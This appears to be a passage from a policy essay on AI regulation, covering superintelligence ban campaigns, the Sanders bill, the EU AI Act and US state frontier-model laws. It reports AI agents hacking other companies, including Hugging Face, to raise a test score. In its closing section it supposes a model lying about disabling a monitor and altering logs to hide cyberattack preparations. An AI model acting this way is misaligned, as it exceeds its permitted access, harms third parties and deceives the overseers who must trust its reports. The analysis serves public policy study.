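In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released another open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the proposal was for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

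The two conditions shift the burden of proof onto anyone who wants to build such a system, but the statement does not specify how to measure either one. The institute's polling found 64 per cent support for the position and 5 per cent for the status quo, so polls could at least track public buy-in. Scientific consensus would be harder to establish, partly because many of the experts on the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. The statement also leaves open who would impose the ban or declare the conditions met.

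A petition to ban superintelligence drew an unusual mix of supporters. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates among the first 50,000 names. The total had passed 134,000 by August 2026, but no government adopted the ban. The demand doesn't accuse anyone, though a note beneath it says that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within a decade. The Future of Life Institute was blunter in its press release, complaining that technology companies were pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without oversight or broad public consent.

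Some campaigners then began to call for individuals to be punished. Unions, religious groups and consumer organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. The Future of Life Institute highlighted one of the declaration's 33 principles, criminal liability for AI executives responsible for certain egregious harms. The institute was also spending $8 million on advertisements aimed at voters in five states, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). In Cohen's terms, it was acting as a moral entrepreneur, although its targets were far more powerful than the teenagers Cohen studied.

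### Requests from inside the industry

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

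Late that month 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. This was a smaller request than the one in 2023. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary.

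They blamed the difficulty on pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even though all would prefer to stop together. This diagnosis resembles Beck's organised irresponsibility and is comfortable for people who work at these companies.

Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly and asking for independent auditors and global rules. According to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis wrote that they agreed a slower pace was needed. Days before Amodei's essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating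 the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

Meanwhile, popular video makers were gathering signatures for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. Team Human's petition page, *#TeamHuman*, blames "a handful of companies" that admit they do not fully understand what they are building.

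### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, turned the call for a ban into a bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It omits the 2025 statement's two conditions for lifting the ban.

The bill would also impose a temporary pause on advanced AI, covering systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Laws usually count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They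 would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The scope of a ban depends on the definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The note to the 2025 statement set a much higher bar, describing systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the sponsors' wording, a regulator could ban a system no better than a competent person, provided it was competent at enough things. Stan describes the bill as covering systems that beat human performance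 in most domains, which is somewhat narrower than the summary's definition.

The sponsors were also much more willing than the letter writers to name culprits. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they promised to stop "AI oligarchs" and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged cases of their AI escaping control and hacking other companies. They accused the three of not backing up earlier promises to halt development if it became unsafe. A company that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

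Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that had endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move soon, and the Democrat Mark Warner told reporters, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

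The table applies the five questions to the three texts that ask for a specific restriction, as of September 2026.

| Question | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Sanders bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would bear it? | AI labs | Developers of superintelligence | Any person or entity |
| Before or after harm? | Before | Before | Before |
| Instrument | Halt in training, then audited protocols | Prohibition | Ban, pause and charters, with prison and dissolution as penalties |
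| Enforcer | Labs themselves, failing that governments | Not stated | A new federal department; courts for prison terms |
| Ground | Uncertain hazard | Uncertain hazard | Uncertain hazard, and broken promises by companies |
| Binding? | No | No | No, a bill without a vote |

The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement are requests for precaution aimed at an industry. The bill combines precaution with elements of a crackdown. Criminal penalties alone would not make it a crackdown, because many ordinary industry regulations allow for them. But the bill's penalties would apply to individual researchers as well as companies, and Cohen's remark about soft targets suggests that prosecutors might find it easier to convict an engineer who ran a forbidden training job than to dissolve one of the most valuable companies in the world.

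### Andreessen's charge of moral panic

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. He wrote that new technologies have regularly set off moral panics and that AI had set off another. He allowed that such a panic may begin with a legitimate concern, but said it inflates that concern into hysteria. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is a machine and, like a toaster, has no wishes of its own. He complained that believers in the danger offered no testable hypothesis.

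Andreessen then explained who gains from regulation using "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the law because they thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers profited because the law removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely expect an AI catastrophe, though he added that some of them are paid for their views. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and cited American banking reform after 2008, which he said had made the biggest banks even bigger.

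But motives do not determine whether a hazard exists. A company can profit from a fire code even where fire is a real danger. The suspicion of self-interest also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in the kind of start-up that costly rules would hurt.

Andreessen's argument is more useful for predicting who will support which rule, though it fits some proposals better than others. The 2023 pause would have stopped OpenAI from training a successor to GPT-4 while letting its competitors catch up, so it would probably have benefited companies that had fallen behind. The charters in the Sanders bill come closer to what Andreessen feared, because a large company can more easily afford to apply for one. But the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would exempt any start-up that trained smaller models.

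The charge of regulatory capture came back when AI industry employees asked for help with slowing down in *Pacing the Frontier*. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed it among the criticisms, along with naivety about China and the objection that the companies could stop by themselves. But executives would ask for regulation whether they wanted a cartel or were frightened, so the request alone doesn't show which. A company would give better evidence of sincerity if it kept supporting a particular bill that cost it more than its rivals.

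The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a rebuttal of Andreessen's technical claim in July 2023, and the Hugging Face break-in has since weakened the claim further. OpenAI's agents did not need to be alive, or to hate anyone, to attack another company's systems for a test score. The incident shows that a machine can pursue a harmful course of action, though not that AI could cause human extinction.

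The letters also lack much of the hostility that Goode and Ben-Yehuda list as a mark of moral panic. Most signatories blame a race between companies, and many work for those companies. The talk of oligarchs in the Sanders release is closer to the language of folk devils.

### Sunstein's objection and his exception

Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution would forbid every option, because each carries risks. This objection does not depend on anyone's motives. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that people think the precautionary principle gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to fear losses more than they value equal gains, and to worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

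A pause on AI could delay the "medical breakthroughs" that Casar himself hopes for, and if only some countries observed it, less careful developers might take the lead. Opponents of sweeping American restrictions have made China one of their central arguments. Sanders replies that the two governments should negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. Amodei and Hassabis had both said earlier in 2026 that they would favour a slowdown or pause if others joined in.

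Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can reliably estimate, and accepts that regulators may act against them without waiting for an estimate. He thinks regulators should still consider cost, choose the cheapest measure that works, and check that the precaution does not create a catastrophic risk of its own. He also thinks it can be worth paying to postpone an irreversible step while knowledge improves. Supporters of a pause can therefore cite him too, at least if the pause is temporary and used for research.

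Sunstein's last condition is the hardest to meet. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and someone who believes that may see second place itself as a catastrophe. If both a pause and a race have a catastrophic worst case, Sunstein's exception does not help in choosing between them, and the choice again depends on how likely each worst case is.

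### When a pause would pay

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose that a pause costs $1 trillion in lost output and that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, which is eight or nine years of the world's production at its present level. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the pause and *q* the probability with it. The pause is worth its cost when

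(*p* − *q*) × $1,000 trillion > $1 trillion,

that is, when it reduces the probability by more than 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. If it cut the risk from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, it would prevent an expected loss of $5 trillion, five times its cost. If it cut the risk from 2 per cent to 1.95 per cent, the expected saving would be $0.5 trillion, and the pause would lose money.

The threshold depends on the values assigned to the pause and the catastrophe. A pause that cost $10 trillion would have to reduce the risk by a full percentage point to be worthwhile. Putting a higher price on the catastrophe lowers the threshold, and many people would say that no price is high enough for human extinction. But most of the disagreement is about how much a pause would reduce the risk, *p* − *q*, which is a separate question from how dangerous AI is.

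One person might think that catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance but that a pause would only postpone it. The pause would then cost $1 trillion without reducing the risk. A second person might put the chance at only 1 per cent but think that a pause would halve it, for an expected saving of, again, $5 trillion. The first person should therefore oppose the pause despite being more worried about catastrophe. A third might think that a pause would hand the lead to a careless developer and raise the risk from 2 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The pause would then do $5 trillion of expected damage on top of its cost.

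Nobody has measured how much a pause would reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Many experts put that risk at around 10 per cent, but their figures are opinions, and even a survey that found perfect agreement on the risk would not measure the reduction. Researchers cannot observe the same period of history both with and without a pause, but they could study some of what the reduction depends on, such as whether outsiders can detect a secret training run and how much safety work gets done in six months.

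Cheaper measures need a smaller reduction in risk to justify their cost. If the tools that the industry's employees asked for in July 2026 cost $1 billion to develop, they would pay for themselves by lowering the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. Nobody has measured that reduction either, but if the tools turned out to be useless, they would waste a thousandth as much money as a useless pause.

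## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the open letters and the Sanders bill, and regulators can fine companies that break it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) combines two aims: a single market in which companies and the public take up AI, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Most duties fall on providers, who develop AI and put it on the European market, even if they are based elsewhere. Others fall on deployers, the organisations and professionals who use it.

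### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The Act bans a few practices outright. According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, these are manipulating people's behaviour, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, using biometric data to infer traits such as sexual orientation, and some predictive policing of individuals. The ban on predictive policing covers some of what Zedner called pre-crime.

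The Act allows high-risk systems but sets heavy requirements for them. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure.

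A third group of rules requires transparency. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. Deployers must label deepfakes. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Gao (2026) gives the example of a shop that would have to put up a notice because its cameras read customers' emotions to choose advertisements.

Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. All providers of these models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent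 impact.

### One model under the systemic-risk rules

The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A company that planned a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore expect to use

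6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

or 3.6 times the threshold.

The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would exceed the computation threshold. It could argue that the model is an exception, but would have to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are equivalent to those of models above it. This matters because better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation.

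The company must then evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it do harmful things (adversarial testing). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The Act gives few details of how to meet these broad duties.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies many of the details. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of models with systemic risk need the last of these. A company that signed it would take on several more specific commitments:

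- It writes a safety framework before release, covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
- It defines in advance what level of risk it will accept, and goes ahead only if the model stays within it.
- It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time of release.
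- It brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find qualified people.
- It sends a first report on a serious incident within a fixed time, which is two days for grave disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Article 55, as reproduced by the legal consultancy activeMind.legal, requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing is not a complete defence either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, notes in its preamble that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. Official European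 standards create that presumption as far as they cover the duty in question.

### Fines

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion.

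The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For prohibited practices, the maximum is 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €2.8 billion.

The Omnibus also allows daily penalties to force a company to cooperate, for example by admitting inspectors. These penalties apply to AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, but not to the model itself. The limit is 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or about €5.5 million a day for this company. The money goes into the EU budget. The Act leaves compensation for people who were harmed to separate liability law.

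### What is in force in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers explained in its preamble that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the date would have raised costs too much.

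| Part of the Act | Applies from | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| General-purpose model duties | 2 August 2025 | In force, but models marketed before that date have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | In force; extra time for marking the output of older systems ended on 2 December |
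| Two new bans, on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 | Not yet in force |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 | Not yet in force |

The delay will have a lasting effect because high-risk systems put on the market before their new deadline are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies now have to take measures to support employees' learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that employees understand it well enough.

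In other respects the Omnibus strengthened enforcement. When inspecting the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If someone obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. But the AI Office must send companies its preliminary findings before it rules against them, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel a fine.

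The Commission has begun to use its powers over general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, called the earlier supervision very cooperative and thought the requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

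The break-ins by AI agents that summer then gave the Commission a harder case. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order." *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. It adds that no official had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. No fine or recall is known to have followed by early December.

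The investigation may depend on an exemption. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A company could argue that its agents escaped during a laboratory test. The Commission could reply that it stopped being a laboratory test once the agents were inside another company's computers. If the company's argument wins, the Act would apply least when a developer first discovers what a new model can do.

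### Precaution or ordinary product safety?

Long before the AI Act, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out conditions for using the principle. Officials may invoke it only after they have identified potentially dangerous effects, carried out as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and found that the evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure they take should be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with similar measures, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and open to review as the science develops.

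Much of the Act does not meet the first conditions because it does not address an uncertain hazard. Lawmakers justified the prohibitions in the Omnibus by saying that the practices contradict EU values and violate fundamental rights. Further research would not change that objection to social scoring. The high-risk rules deal with faults such as bias, inaccuracy and weak security, which engineers already know how to look for, and rules against known dangers are usually called preventive rather than precautionary.

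On a rival reading, the Act is product-safety law applied to software. Its drafters built the high-risk rules on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general scheme for products such as toys and lifts. Under that scheme, lawmakers set essential requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details. A manufacturer's product is presumed to comply if it follows the standards, and national authorities check products already on sale. The Act also stops member states from adding their own restrictions unless it allows them, which makes sense for a law meant to keep goods moving across borders.

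The systemic-risk rules fit this reading less well. Nobody can yet say how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon or to escape its developer's control, and there is no settled standard for testing either risk. The Code's safety chapter expressly recognises the precautionary principle for systemic risks that cannot be fully assessed from the available data. These rules are moderately precautionary. They also reverse the order in the 2000 Communication, which puts scientific evaluation before the decision to act. Here, the amount of computation triggers the duties, and the company then does much of the evaluation.

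How well the Act meets the Commission's other guidelines varies.

The Act is fairly proportionate, because duties grow with the risk and small companies get simpler paperwork. The Commission wrote in 2000 that a total ban may not be a proportionate response to a potential risk. Unlike the Sanders bill, the Act does not ban any model for being too powerful.

Whether the AI Act's rules for frontier models are consistent with EU rules for other products depends on which products one compares. They look normal beside the rules for machinery, where manufacturers do much of their own checking, but lenient beside those for medicines, pesticides and food additives. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* lists these products as exceptions to the usual rule that consumers must demonstrate a danger. The burden of proof has shifted only partly to the provider of an AI model, which must produce evidence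 about the model's safety but need not persuade a regulator before release.

The Act is weakest on costs and benefits. The Commission assessed the likely costs of its original proposal in 2021, before lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Omnibus later acknowledged that compliance was a heavier burden than expected.

The Act requires regular reviews, and the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. The Commission's 2000 guidelines on the precautionary principle tied review to new scientific data, but the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because standards and authorities were late, not because anyone had found the systems safer than lawmakers had thought.

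### Objections from both sides

Many companies say the Act burdens them to prevent speculative harms. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

The Omnibus shows that the companies were right about some of the costs. But most of the relief did not address the objection that the rules target speculative harms. Lawmakers postponed the rules on hiring, credit and education, where an unfair decision harms an identifiable person today. They kept the systemic-risk duties, which address more speculative harms but affect only the few companies that can afford to train the models they cover. The attack on Hugging Face also made cyberattacks, one of the Code's four risks, much less speculative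 than they had been in 2025.

Civil society groups have the opposite complaint, that companies largely assess themselves. In 2023, more than 100 organisations objected to a clause that lets a provider decide its system is not high-risk even though Annex III lists its use. The clause stayed in the Act. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, but the Omnibus reduced the information it has to register. Among systems that do count as high-risk under Annex III, outside bodies assess only biometric ones, such as facial recognition. AI in regulated products does not automatically need an outside assessment either.

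The same problem affects frontier models. A company that signs the Code sets its own limits on acceptable risk and judges whether its model is within them. The AI Office can check the company's work, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. National enforcement was also late. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had named a single point of contact, which was due in August 2025.

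Self-assessment is common in product law, and it can work when standards are good and companies that violate them have a real chance of being caught. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it find out what companies leave out of their reports. For now, though, the critics have the stronger case on frontier models, because the standards are unfinished and the companies know far more about their models than the people checking them do.

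### Who has to answer under the Act

The Act contains several measures, so the five questions need an answer for each.

| Question | Prohibited practices | High-risk systems | Transparency | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it? | Providers and deployers | Mainly providers; some duties for deployers | Providers and deployers | Providers |
| Before or after harm? | Before | Before, with monitoring afterwards | Before | Before, with incident reports afterwards |
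| Instrument | Bans, fines | Standards, records, assessments | Notices, labels, marks | Notification, tests, safeguards, reports |
| Enforcer | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | The same | The same | AI Office |
| Ground | Mostly a broken norm | Mostly a known hazard | Deception | Uncertain hazard |
| Binding in December 2026? | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes |

Most of the Act regulates industry. Its bans on certain practices come closest to a crackdown in their reasoning, since they rest on the view that the conduct is wrong, but many of the likely offenders are companies and public authorities, and the Act restrains the police too.

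The AI Act mostly does not apply to private individuals. Someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no duties as a deployer, an exemption that the Slovenian regulator AKOS also lists in its public guidance. A teenager who posts a deepfake of a friend for fun does not break the Act's labelling rule, though other laws may apply. A freelance photographer or self-employed consultant who makes a deepfake for a client would have to label it, because a deployer can be a person as well as a company.

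The new bans on sexual material could also apply to such a person, but only if they used the system for the purpose of making it. Lawmakers acknowledged in the Omnibus that member states may attach penalties of a criminal nature to these bans, so they are the part of the Act most likely to lead to an individual being punished.

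## United States laws and bills on the most powerful AI models

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, but as of early December 2026 only California's is in force. All three laws require developers to disclose how they deal with severe risks, but none lets an official stop the release of a model because it is dangerous. Several members of Congress now want to give the federal government that power.

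### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, at a computing cost of over $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required annual outside audits and reports of safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

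The liability clause let the attorney general sue a developer if its violation of the bill caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. On top of damages, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. Developers could not use contracts to pass this liability on to their customers.

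Opponents, including OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's firm, said the bill would drive companies out of California or discourage them from publishing their models, since a developer can't control what strangers do with a published model. But the clause made a developer pay for misuse only if the attorney general showed that the developer had broken one of its duties, the broadest of which was to take reasonable care.

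An earlier version of SB 1047 would also have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so prosecutors could have charged individual executives who signed false certificates. Wiener removed the perjury provision in August 2024, after companies including Anthropic asked for changes.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He then convened a group of experts to propose an alternative, and they reported in June 2025. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill that followed, SB 53, as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. SB 53 also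 selects models by size, so his main objection to SB 1047 applies to it too, but it requires much less of the companies it covers.

### Three state laws on one template

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois copied most of it.

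The California statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The other two states use the same definition.

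Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do if it is, how they prevent theft of the model, and how they manage risks from using it inside the company. Each company chooses its own thresholds for danger, but it violates the law if it breaks its framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

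New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was closer to SB 1047 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill on 19 December 2025, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer contains the prohibition, and the maximum penalties are now $1 million and $3 million.

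The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a requirement that large developers hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit mainly checks whether the company followed its framework and published what it should have, so an auditor could approve a company that followed a poor framework.

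| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 FLOP | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
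| If there is imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who seeks the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

In New York and Illinois, large developers must also file an ownership statement and share the cost of administering the law. The responsible agency can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement.

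The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They protect those who reasonably believe that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to keep them quiet. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported. A programmer who discovered a problem by chance would have to rely on general whistleblower law, as would any employee in New York.

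California also makes it easier for a covered employee to win in court. Once the employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This reversed burden of proof protects the employee, whereas the one in the Dangerous Dogs Act worked against the dog's owner.

### A model that deceives its testers

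Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. On the morning of Monday 1 March 2027, its staff discover that the model has deceived its testers. Training used three times the computing threshold, and the company's revenue is four times the revenue threshold, so the company is a large frontier developer under all three laws. New York's law applies only if the company develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York.

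Whether the company has to report the deception depends on what the test was for. Under all three laws, deception is a critical safety incident only if the model used it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the test was designed to see whether the model would lie about switching off a monitoring tool, and it lied, the company does not have to file an incident report. If the testers were checking its programming skills and found that it had altered the logs to hide preparations for a cyberattack, the company would probably have to report it. The company is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported, and it has an interest in deciding that the risk has not materially increased.

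If the deception is a critical safety incident, the deadlines are:

- Tuesday morning, 2 March, for telling the police or another suitable authority, if the company has found an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Thursday morning, 4 March, for reporting to the New York office, the Illinois emergency agency and the Illinois attorney general.
- Tuesday 16 March for reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services.

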